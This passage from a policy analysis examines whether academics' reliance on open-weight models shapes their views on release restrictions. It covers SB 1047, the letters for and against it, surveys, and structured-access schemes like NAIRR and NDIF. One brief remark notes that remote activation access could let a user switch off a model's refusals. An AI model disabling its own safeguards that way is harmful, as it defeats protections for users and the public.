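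Li's argument relied heavily on a "kill switch" that she believed the bill required in every large model. She reasoned that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that someone could later delete. But according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, developers only had to be able to shut down models they controlled, and downloaded models would contain no such switch. TIME reported that the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, had described this amendment in July, before Li's article appeared. She may have been relying on an older version of the bill. In *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, the AI Alliance objected to a draft that seemed to require developers to halt all derivative models as well. A weaker form of Li's argument still applies after the amendment, because a company that might be liable for misuse has a reason to keep its weights private.

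Li also had a commercial stake. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that she was reportedly developing an AI startup, and TIME reported that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had invested in it. The firm had set up a website urging people to write to legislators against the bill. The author's note beside Li's article described her only as a computer scientist, so her stake as a founder was harder for readers to see than her stake as an academic.

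Li wrote that she was not against regulating AI, and her later work supports this. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he chose her as one of three leaders of a working group on the largest AI models. The California State Senate cited the group's work as background to SB 53, which California adopted instead and which still lets developers publish weights. Her role is therefore consistent with both a principled objection to SB 1047's methods and a wish to protect open models.

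Researchers at seven University of California campuses, along with postdocs and graduate students at Stanford and the University of Southern California, also signed a statement against the bill. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, which led a business coalition against the bill, published extracts. It named the campuses but not the signers, and did not say how many there were. From what they called a "researcher-centric" perspective, the signers feared that companies would release fewer open models, which would harm research, and thought the bill's short-term exemptions for open-weight models were inadequate. They also expected the bill to damage the economy and California's position in AI.

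The same researchers dismissed the bill's benefits as "questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical" and doubted that anyone could forecast AI risk scientifically. Someone who wanted to keep open models might reach that view through motivated reasoning, but a computer scientist could also reach it after years of finding tests of model capabilities unreliable. But if nobody can forecast the risk, a low estimate is as doubtful as a high one, and the statement gives no reason to prefer the low one.

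*Open Letter*, which asked Newsom for a veto, has the longest list of opponents, with 228 signatures by mid-September. Most came from founders, investors, executives and engineers. The letter is short and mostly about California's economy, but some academics added personal messages. Joseph Gonzalez, a Berkeley professor, wrote that the bill would end the development of open models and that AI research, including safety research, needed them. William Wang of UC Santa Barbara feared that the bill would divert money from teaching and research on UC campuses. Surya Ganguli of Stanford argued that open source had driven progress in operating systems and computer security, and that the state should regulate how people use AI instead.

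Siddhartha Jain, a researcher at Nvidia with access to far more GPUs than Gonzalez, made nearly the same argument. Jain wrote that the open-source community relied on models pretrained by large organisations, and that the bill would make publishing them too risky.

Yann LeCun made the academics' case most bluntly, warning that without open-source AI there would be "no academic research on large models", while Meta would be fine (The Nation, 2024). He was exaggerating, because academics study closed models through APIs. LeCun signed the veto letter as a professor at New York University, but he was also Meta's chief AI scientist.

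Companies cited universities' dependence on open models in their own campaign. IBM and Meta had launched the AI Alliance with more than 50 founding members and collaborators, including Berkeley, Cornell and Imperial College London. In its statement against SB 1047, the alliance mentioned that member universities used open models for scientific research, and claimed that 25 experts shared its view that open source was the more secure approach. It was probably referring to Kapoor and colleagues' marginal-risk framework, which had 25 authors and more mixed findings.

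### Academics for SB 1047

The 81 people who signed *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* disagreed about which risks were most serious, but all wanted Newsom to sign the bill. Most of their reasons concerned the public. They argued that companies under commercial pressure would not keep voluntary promises, and that the victims of a disaster should not have to bear its cost.

The signers, who included Stephen Casper, later the lead on *Open Technical Problems*, wrote that many of them used both open- and closed-weight models daily and that open models helped with certain kinds of research. But they accepted that some AI research might become too dangerous to pursue, as researchers in other fields sometimes conclude about their own projects. So people whose research depends on open weights can support a rule that might reduce the supply of open models. The signers gave up fairly little,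 though, because the bill would not have taken away any model they were using.

The signers went too far when they argued that liability would stop a release only if the developer itself thought the risk was too high. Suppose a company sees a 1% chance that criminals will use its model in an attack that causes $500 million of damage. It is sure that they could have done the same with a search engine, in which case the bill would not hold it responsible. But it thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a court will get this wrong:

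0.01 × 0.2 × $500 million = $1 million

In this example, releasing the weights adds no harm, but the company can avoid an expected cost of $1 million by keeping them private. If it earns little from open models, it may well keep them private. Li probably overestimated what universities would lose, and the bill's academic supporters probably underestimated it.

Four of the supporters had already written to California's leaders on 7 August, the day after Li's article. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), they argued only from the public interest. They warned that criminals could use the next generation of AI to attack infrastructure or develop weapons, and that autonomous agents would add to the danger. They called the bill "remarkably light-touch" because it required no licence and let companies assess their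 own risks. They did not mention open models or university research.

Two of the four have backgrounds relevant to interpreting the letter. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, founded Creative Commons, which provides licences for sharing creative work freely, but his belief in openness did not lead him to oppose the bill. Stuart Russell directs a Berkeley centre that studies how to keep AI under human control, a field that gains attention and funding if policymakers take the danger seriously.

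### Comparing the signers

The two public lists allow a rough comparison, using the titles that people gave when they signed.

| | Letter asking for a veto | Academics' letter for the bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All signers | 228 | 81 |
| University staff or students | 21 | 81 |
| Professors of any rank, including emeritus | 9 | 29 |
| Students | 8 | 37 |
| At UC Berkeley | 4 | 28 |

These numbers do not show that academics favoured the bill. Its supporters wrote a letter specifically for academics, while anyone could sign the one asking for a veto, and many academic opponents may have signed only the University of California statement. People with strong feelings are also more likely to sign. If 7,000 academics supported a bill and 3,000 opposed it, but 1% of supporters and 3% of opponents signed letters, there would be 70 academic signatures for the bill and 90 against it.

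About 45 of the bill's 81 academic supporters gave a title in computer science, machine learning or a closely related field. These fields depend most on open models, so this much support from them would be surprising if dependence alone decided people's views. The other supporters included five law professors, several mathematicians, a physicist and a doctoral student in civil engineering, most of whom probably have less use for model weights. Most academics on the veto list did not state a field, so the two groups are hard to compare.

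Neither list records who uses open models, and university titles can hide company ties. Ion Stoica and Matei Zaharia signed the veto letter as Berkeley professors, but they also co-founded Databricks, which publishes the open model DBRX. At least five signatories of the letter supporting the bill worked at centres whose names refer to AI governance, AI security, existential risk or human-compatible AI. A legislator could not tell from either letter who held shares in an AI company or had a grant to study catastrophic risk.

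An academic's university is a poor guide to their view of the bill, as Berkeley shows. The university was a founding member of the AI Alliance, which opposed the bill. The first three names on the veto list were Berkeley professors, and some Berkeley researchers signed the University of California statement. But more than a third of the academics who signed the supporting letter worked or studied there. Many of them may know one another, and colleagues' influence could explain the cluster as well as the models they use could.

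### What researchers told a survey in 2019

Surveys can avoid some of these problems because researchers choose whom to ask. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues emailed 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading AI conferences. In September and October 2019, while OpenAI was still releasing GPT-2 in stages, 524 of them (17%) answered at least part of the survey.

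Each respondent rated how openly researchers should share three aspects of their work, chosen at random from seven. While 84% said researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, only 22% said the same of the trained model. Respondents generally thought researchers should be encouraged, rather than required, to share code, training data and models. Separately, 59% agreed that institutions should review the ethical implications of research before publishing it (20% strongly and 39% somewhat). People who knew more about AI safety, or wanted the field to give it higher priority, were more likely to agree.

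Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between academics and company researchers on sharing, but this is only weak evidence that workplace didn't matter. At most about 225 people rated the sharing of trained models, since each respondent saw only three of the seven aspects. If two thirds of them were academics, the share who thought models must always be shared would have had to differ between the groups by about 11 percentage points to be significant, so a smaller but still important difference would have gone undetected.

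The survey is also a poor guide to opinion in 2026. It predates ChatGPT and most of the models academics now download, and it asked what researchers should do with their own work, not whether governments should stop Alibaba or Meta from publishing weights. A researcher could support ethical review at her university and still oppose a legal restriction on companies.

In 2019, survey respondents trusted Facebook (now Meta) less than any other American technology company to develop AI in the public interest. They also gave low ratings to the three Chinese companies in the survey, including Alibaba. Meta and Alibaba later released Llama and Qwen, the two open model families that academics have used most. Academics evidently came to rely on companies that many of them distrusted, although the survey can't show whether using the models has since made them more trusting.

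### The companies' letters of July 2026

The open letters of July 2026 came from companies. On 24 July about 25 of them, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face, signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged the American government not to restrict open models prematurely. By 2 August, 235 organisations had signed it. Willison (2026) wrote in a blog post, *Open letters about AI development*, that it was reasonable to fear such a restriction after what had happened to Claude Fable 5. According to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*, more than 200 startups had sent the government a separate letter on 22 July opposing an outright ban, because they were worried about their own access to foreign models.

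Fortune (2026) lists wider access for startups and universities among the main claims in the companies' letter, along with more competition and better security. The companies pointed out that training an advanced model can cost billions of dollars, which universities cannot afford. They also defended distillation, which academics use too. Microsoft's copy of the letter proposes targeted laws against the unlawful extraction of closed models' abilities instead of broad restrictions on distillation.

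The claim about universities is largely correct, but it supports releasing small models more strongly than releasing the largest ones, which few academics can run. A rule restricting only the largest models would suit many universities, but not a company whose business depends on the most capable open models.

OpenAI signed the letter later, TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* reported. OpenAI makes most of its money from closed models but also publishes GPT-OSS, so it has interests on both sides. A company's financial interests are easier to trace than a professor's motives, but it can still be hard to predict the company's position from them.

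The letter is not evidence of what academics thought in July 2026. Organisations signed it, it predates China's draft export controls by nearly three months, and it concerns American policy. Academics' reactions to the Chinese draft would be especially informative. If a professor opposes an American ban but is indifferent to a Chinese one that would deprive her of the same models, her objection is probably political. If she opposes both equally, she could be objecting because she depends on the models or because she believes in openness generally.

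### Testing whether dependence changes estimates of risk

A survey could separate these explanations if it measured both dependence and risk estimates in the same people, which Zhang and colleagues did not attempt. Like theirs, it should sample researchers who have recently published papers, to include people who would never sign a letter. It would need professors who rely on open weights, professors in the same fields who don't, and employees of closed laboratories.

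The researchers could measure dependence partly by counting how many of each person's recent papers needed model weights. They could also ask how many months of work each person would lose if companies stopped releasing new models. The answers would be easier to exaggerate than the paper counts, but they would cover current projects.

Letters combine several judgements that the survey should separate. Respondents could all read about the same model and the same misuse, then estimate the chance of serious harm, the share of that chance due to the release, the size of the harm, and the benefit of release. They would also need the same baseline for judging that share.

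The main test would be an experiment with academics who depend on open weights. All would read the same description of a 30-billion-weight model and its safety tests. Half would learn that a proposed rule would stop the release of such models, and the other half that the rule would let universities keep using them. The two groups would have the same knowledge and earlier beliefs on average, so if the first group gave lower estimates of the risk, the threat to their work would be the likely cause. If the estimates matched but more of the first group opposed the rule, that threat would be affecting their support for the rule but not their judgement of the risk.

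Such an experiment would have to be larger than the 2019 survey. Suppose that answers about the release's share of the harm, on a scale from 0 to 100, have a standard deviation of 25 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 5 points at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² ÷ 5² ≈ 392 people

The two groups together need 784 respondents who depend on open weights. If 17% of people reply, as in 2019, and half of those who reply depend on open weights, the researchers would have to invite about 9,200 people, three times as many as Zhang and colleagues did.

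Some respondents might deliberately give low figures to influence policy. To detect this, the survey could include questions whose answers will later be known, such as how much a certain model helps beginners in a trial that has not yet reported its results. The survey would offer a random half of respondents a bonus for accuracy. If the bonus narrowed the gap between researchers who depend on open models and those who don't, some of them had been misreporting their beliefs. If the gap remained, they probably believed what they wrote, as the students in Babcock and colleagues' bargaining experiments seem to have done. The trial's results would also show which group was more accurate.

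Repeating the survey each year would show whether researchers' estimates of risk change when their dependence on open models does. If licensing in China delayed new Qwen models, for example, researchers who use Qwen would be affected and those who use Google's Gemma would not. The survey team could then check whether the two groups' estimates moved apart, though Qwen users who switched to another model might also change their estimates because of what they learned from it.

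Privacy would be a serious obstacle. Zhang and colleagues could not release individual answers because AI researchers are a small enough group that readers might identify the respondents. Listing the models that each person's laboratory relies on would make them much easier to identify. The answers would have to stay with the team that collected them, so it matters who is on that team. Open Philanthropy, which also funds research on AI risk, helped fund the 2019 survey, so critics might suspect a bias towards restrictions. A study funded by Nvidia would face the opposite suspicion. Critics would find the results easier to trust if supporters and opponents of release restrictions ran the study together and agreed on the questions and analysis before seeing any answers.

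## Giving researchers access without public release

A government that restricted the release of weights could still let university researchers work with the models. With structured access, researchers use a model under controlled conditions, sometimes with access to its internals, while someone else keeps the weights. Governments can also lend universities computing power or fund open models themselves. If these arrangements worked well enough, a professor would lose little when a company stopped publishing weights, and her opinion of a restriction would no longer depend on how it affected her research.

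### Access through the developer

American academics can get free credits for the APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face through the federal National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), according to *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research* (2026), UCR Research Computing's guide for researchers at the University of California, Riverside. The credits cover the cost of using an API but don't change what it returns, so they mainly help people who send a model questions and study its answers.

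Fine-tuning APIs go a little further, but researchers can use only the training methods that the developer offers.

A few companies also work directly with selected research projects, in what *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, 2026) calls "Deep Partnerships." Each company sets its own expectations and deadlines. A partnership might give a professor more than the standard service, but the company then takes part in research that may be about its own product.

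### Experiments inside someone else's copy

The US National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), based at Northeastern University, keeps large open-weight models loaded on a shared cluster and lets researchers read and change the models' activations, the numbers that pass between layers. NDIF's *Get Started* describes the service as free for researchers. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) explains how it works.

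In one example, a researcher gives Llama 3.1 8B the words "The truth is the" and sets three neurons in a middle layer to a high value. The model then reverses the meaning, continuing with something like "lie" instead of "truth". To run this remotely, she writes a few lines of Python on her own computer that specify the model, the prompt, the three neurons and the result she wants to keep. Before anything runs, software called NNsight turns her instructions into an "intervention graph", which records each operation and where in the model it reads or changes a value.

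NNsight sends the graph to NDIF as a text file. The largest models don't fit on one machine, so several groups of GPUs each hold a slice of the weights. Every group receives the whole graph, and together the groups run the model on her prompt and carry out her operations at the marked points. The server then collects the results and notifies her computer, which downloads only the values she asked to save.

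Doing the work on the server avoids moving a great deal of data. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, and each produces 16,384 numbers for every token. At two bytes per number, the activations for a prompt of 1,000 tokens come to:

126 × 16,384 × 2 bytes × 1,000 ≈ 4.1 GB

If the researcher only needs to know how much her change affected the probability of one word, the server can calculate that and send back a single number. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with Petals, which spreads a model over many people's machines and returns the activations so that users can alter them on their own computers. The two ran unmodified models at about the same speed, but NDIF was much faster when the experiment changed the model's internals.

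They also compared NDIF with loading a model on a university's own machine, using models of 125 million to 66 billion weights. Running a model remotely added a roughly constant delay, but the lab no longer had to load the weights, which took longer for larger models. In their tests, NDIF was faster for models with three billion weights or more.

Access to a hosted model can be better than a download for studying the internals of very large models. A lab with four H100s can't run Llama 3.1 405B at full precision, but NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists it among the models available. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 papers on how models work internally. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%. Much stronger open models existed by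 then, so many researchers had not benefited from their release.

*eDIF* (2025) describes a smaller European counterpart that accepts the same NNsight requests, runs them on Nvidia RTX A6000 workstation GPUs and handles them in the order they arrive.

Neither service would solve the problem created by a release restriction, because both depend on models that companies have already published. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that NDIF offers no access to GPT-4 or Claude, but argue that companies could adopt the same design without releasing their weights. Anthropic had already built a tool called Garçon that let its own staff inspect large models remotely, so the idea is feasible inside a company.

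Opening such a tool to outsiders would be riskier. A user who can read everything inside a model might copy its weights, and one who can change its activations might switch off its refusals. NDIF lets users work on a copy of the weights and keeps the original out of reach. This protects other users' experiments but would not satisfy a company that wanted to keep its weights secret. The company would have to limit what an experiment could return. Still, whoever runs the service can log requests and cut off a user, which nobody can do once the weights are public.

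### Public computing

NAIRR began as a pilot in January 2024 under the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main American funder of basic research outside medicine. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, reports that NAIRR connected about 900 research teams and educators with computers, data and models in its first two and a half years.

The pilot's capacity is modest. CSET estimated in 2024 that its first machines together equalled about 5,000 H100s, but 87.5% of that came from Summit, an older supercomputer due to close in October 2024. The other machines equalled only about 625 H100s. In January 2026, Dahan listed 1,360 H100-class GPUs at five university centres, along with many older ones. NAIRR's users share these machines with other scientists.

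Researchers requested nearly 100 million GPU-hours in the first year, according to *One Year In* by OpenMined, a non-profit that takes part in the pilot. The 1,360 newer GPUs could supply about 11.9 million hours a year if they ran nonstop, roughly an eighth as much. Applicants may ask for more than they need, and some wanted older GPUs, but even half the requested hours would far exceed what the newer GPUs could supply.

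Companies fill part of the gap. Voltage Park, a cloud company, donated a million H100-hours, according to NSF. That is about 104 times what the lab in earlier examples would use by running four GPUs for 100 days. But donations can stop. In January 2026 Dahan listed the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "on pause".

Applicants may also wait up to three months for a decision and then one to three weeks to get access to the machine, and they must finish within 12 months. Most AI projects last about four months, so a student could spend nearly as long waiting as working. Applications for a newer start-up option, for projects of up to three months, take about two weeks to review. Better-resourced universities have also used national computers the most. Allen and Taufer report that between 2014 and 2023, about 71% of the users of these shared machines worked at R1 universities, the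 American institutions that do the most research.

Government Executive (2026) reports that the pilot, which was due to end in January 2026, is becoming permanent. In September NSF awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center. The centre will run a single website for applications, train users and coordinate the existing providers. The award averages $7 million a year and has to cover these tasks, so it won't buy many GPUs.

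Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol has about 5,448 Nvidia GPUs, and Dawn in Cambridge had about 1,024 Intel GPUs in April 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's answer to Parliament (Narayan, 2026). Narayan also said that the government plans to expand the national AI Research Resource, which includes both machines, twentyfold by 2030. A newer Cambridge machine, Zenith, entered early service in August, according to the University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide*. In the EU, the JUPITER supercomputer at Jülich in Germany has about 24,000 Nvidia GPUs, but it serves all the sciences.

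UKRI's *AI open access call* (2026), from Britain's main public research funder, offered between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI for each project. The smallest award would run four GPUs for about 17 months. The largest is more than the roughly 980,000 GPU-hours Ai2 needed to pretrain the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3, so a British university could in principle train a comparable model. But the call had 8 million hours in total, enough for only five awards of the maximum size.

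Computing power doesn't replace weights, however, and may increase researchers' demand for them. A lab with four GPUs loses nothing directly when a rule blocks the release of a two-trillion-parameter model. If the lab wins time on 60 H100s, the same rule keeps it from using a model it could otherwise run.

### Models built with public money

Universities and institutes can use public computing to train their own models instead of relying on companies' weights. BLOOM, a 2022 model with 176 billion weights, was an early attempt, and Besiroglu and colleagues note that GENCI, a French public organisation, supported it. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released the first Apertus models, with up to 70 billion weights, in September 2025. K2 Horizon has up to 375 billion weights.

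Ai2 is a non-profit rather than a public body, but its Olmo 3 shows what a model with a published training process can achieve outside a large company. In November 2025, its developers called the reasoning version the strongest fully open model of its kind, though it had little competition because few developers publish everything. Most researchers still choose company models, which may partly reflect habit but suggests that few see fully open models as an equal substitute.

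These models are public releases too, so a release restriction could apply to them, as Fei-Fei Li warned about SB 1047. That bill's threshold is still some way off. If Isambard-AI's chips are about as fast as H100s and run at 40% of their peak speed, the whole machine could do this much in a year:

5,448 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁵ operations

This is below SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶, even with every other project cancelled for a year, but well above the EU's 10²⁵. A machine twenty times as powerful would pass the bill's threshold within a month.

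### What each arrangement replaces

The table applies three of these arrangements to the uses of open models that CSET identified.

| Research use | Company API with fine-tuning | Remote access to internals, as at NDIF | Publicly funded open model on public computers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | Partly: only the developer's methods | Partly: small added components | Yes |
| Examining internals | Partly: at most some output probabilities | Yes | Yes |
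| Compression | No | No: the user can imitate it but gets no smaller model | Yes |
| Modifying the design | No | Partly: the user can simulate a change but not measure a gain in speed | Yes |
| Continued pretraining | No | No | Yes, with a large award |
| Combining models | No | Partly: by training a small connecting part | Yes |
| Testing hardware | No | No | Yes, on the researcher's own devices |
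| Prompting | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not of the chatbots the public uses |

The "partly" entries for NDIF are inferences. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues explain that users can change how a model draws on earlier text, update weights and run training loops, but they didn't test the service on each of these uses.

Remote access comes closest to replacing downloaded weights when researchers want to examine a model's internals. Fine-tuning was far more common in CSET's sample, and the substitutes for it are weaker. The option in the last column looks best because researchers still download weights, but downloading Apertus doesn't help a researcher who wants to study Qwen's own biases.

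A national laboratory could support nearly all of these uses by hosting a restricted model in a secure environment, like the one NAIRR already includes for approved researchers analysing confidential federal data. Approved researchers could fine-tune the model, compress it or examine its internals, as long as the weights stayed on the laboratory's machine. They could not test it on a phone, and a university abroad might not qualify for access. The developer would also have to trust the laboratory's security, because theft of the weights would have the same result as releasing them.

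### Who controls the access

The main objection to structured access is that it makes researchers dependent on whoever runs it. A developer that runs the access itself can favour friendly researchers, and it may see a rival idea before the inventor publishes it. Companies also have a role in some public arrangements. NDIF users need the model provider's permission, which they get through Hugging Face. The committee that matches NAIRR projects to machines includes a representative of every provider.

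Independent administrators can limit this influence. At least two peer reviewers assess each NAIRR proposal before the matching committee sees it, and applicants who want only government-funded machines can ask to stay hidden from the companies. A professor who plans to test Anthropic's models for dangerous behaviour could use this protection, unless she also needs credits from Anthropic. Researchers can also get access through a national laboratory. *Argonne Unveils AI Inference Service for Research Community* (Jamison, 2026) reported in May that Argonne, a US national laboratory, had begun to offer researchers models from Google, Meta and OpenAI through its own service.

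Independent administrators still see the research, and they have their own priorities. UKRI's call favoured fields such as fusion energy and medical research. The government also reserved the right to pause projects for urgent national needs, though it promised as much notice as possible. Such a pause is a milder risk than a sudden withdrawal like that of Codex, but it could still cause a doctoral student to miss a deadline.

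The best protection against changes and withdrawals is a fixed version of the model. Labs that download the weights can keep one themselves. A company that offers structured access could promise to keep each version available for, say, five years after the last paper that used it. Few companies would want to pay for that with a large model, so the promise would be more credible if a public laboratory held a copy.

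Terms of use can also prevent criticism. A company might forbid researchers to publish successful attacks on its safeguards, or block the accounts of people who attempt them. Legislators could pair any release restriction with a requirement that developers give qualified researchers access and don't sue or ban them for testing in good faith. Downloading weights doesn't fully protect critics, since some licences restrict how people use a model and some open-weight developers don't rule out legal action.

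### Testing whether the stake matters

Researchers who depend on open weights would have less reason to oppose restrictions if they were guaranteed access to every restricted model. A drop in their opposition would mean that this dependence had influenced their views, but if they still objected, it would probably be for other reasons, such as distrust of large companies or a belief that the risk is small.

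If researchers became less opposed to release restrictions once they had another way to use the models, that would not show that they had been biased. Suppose releasing a model's weights would bring $8 million in benefits, $3 million of it from university research. If a national laboratory made the same research possible without public release, publishing the weights would add only $5 million. An unbiased researcher who put the expected harm at $5 million would then rightly go from supporting release to being indifferent. Motivated reasoning would show up in a researcher's estimate of the harm. Hosting the model for academics doesn't change what criminals could do with a public copy, so if her estimate of that harm rose once her own access was secure, she had probably been underestimating it.

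Persistent opposition is also hard to interpret. A researcher may doubt the promise of access, perhaps because she remembers that Claude Fable 5 disappeared three days after its release, or she may need to do something that the laboratory doesn't allow. The test should compare researchers with different needs. A hosted model would give researchers who only examine internals nearly everything they need, but would give very little to those who compress models for phones. If opposition fell only in the first group, their stake in access would be the most likely explanation.

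Public computing could provide a useful test because UKRI chooses some projects partly at random. After expert review, it sorts applications into three tiers and may use a lottery to choose among those in the middle tier. Lottery winners and losers should be similar on average, so a later difference in their views would probably be due to the award. The expected effect is the opposite, though, because winners can run larger open models and so have more to lose from a size threshold. If this stake affects their views, they should oppose a threshold more strongly than losers do.

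A single call would be too small to detect a modest effect. Eight million GPU-hours could support at most 160 projects of the minimum size. Suppose a lottery had decided all of them, and 160 losers also answered. With the same spread of answers as in the survey proposed earlier, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of:

(1.96 + 0.84) × 25 × √(2 ÷ 160) ≈ 8 points out of 100

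A real lottery would decide only some of the awards, so the detectable difference would be larger. Several years of results might be enough.

No programme has run such a test yet. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* counts teams and students and describes successful projects, but does not report participants' views on release restrictions. The evidence is indirect and mixed.

In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues worried that academics were losing the ability to scrutinise large models. They wanted developers to share more pretrained models, especially for public benefit, but they also recommended structured access, outside audits and public computing that gives priority to research on safety and interpretability. So people who care about academic access don't necessarily insist on releasing everything.

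Li's position suggests that access alone might not end opposition to release restrictions. After the veto of SB 1047, she joined Klyman and colleagues in urging governments to keep investing in academic AI, but public computing would not have addressed her objections about innovation and liability. Her case is weak evidence, however, because nobody had offered her assured access.

Some supporters of public computing care about who sets the research agenda, a concern that company credits would not address. Inside Higher Ed quoted Bronson Messer of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in 2024 as saying that he didn't want to leave questions of bias in AI to Meta or Google. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University professor with a NAIRR award, wanted universities to imagine uses of AI beyond those of the technology companies. Both were supporting a programme they took part in, so it is hard to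 separate their principles from their interests. Offering such researchers a choice between a company's programme and an equally capable public one would show how much they care who runs it.
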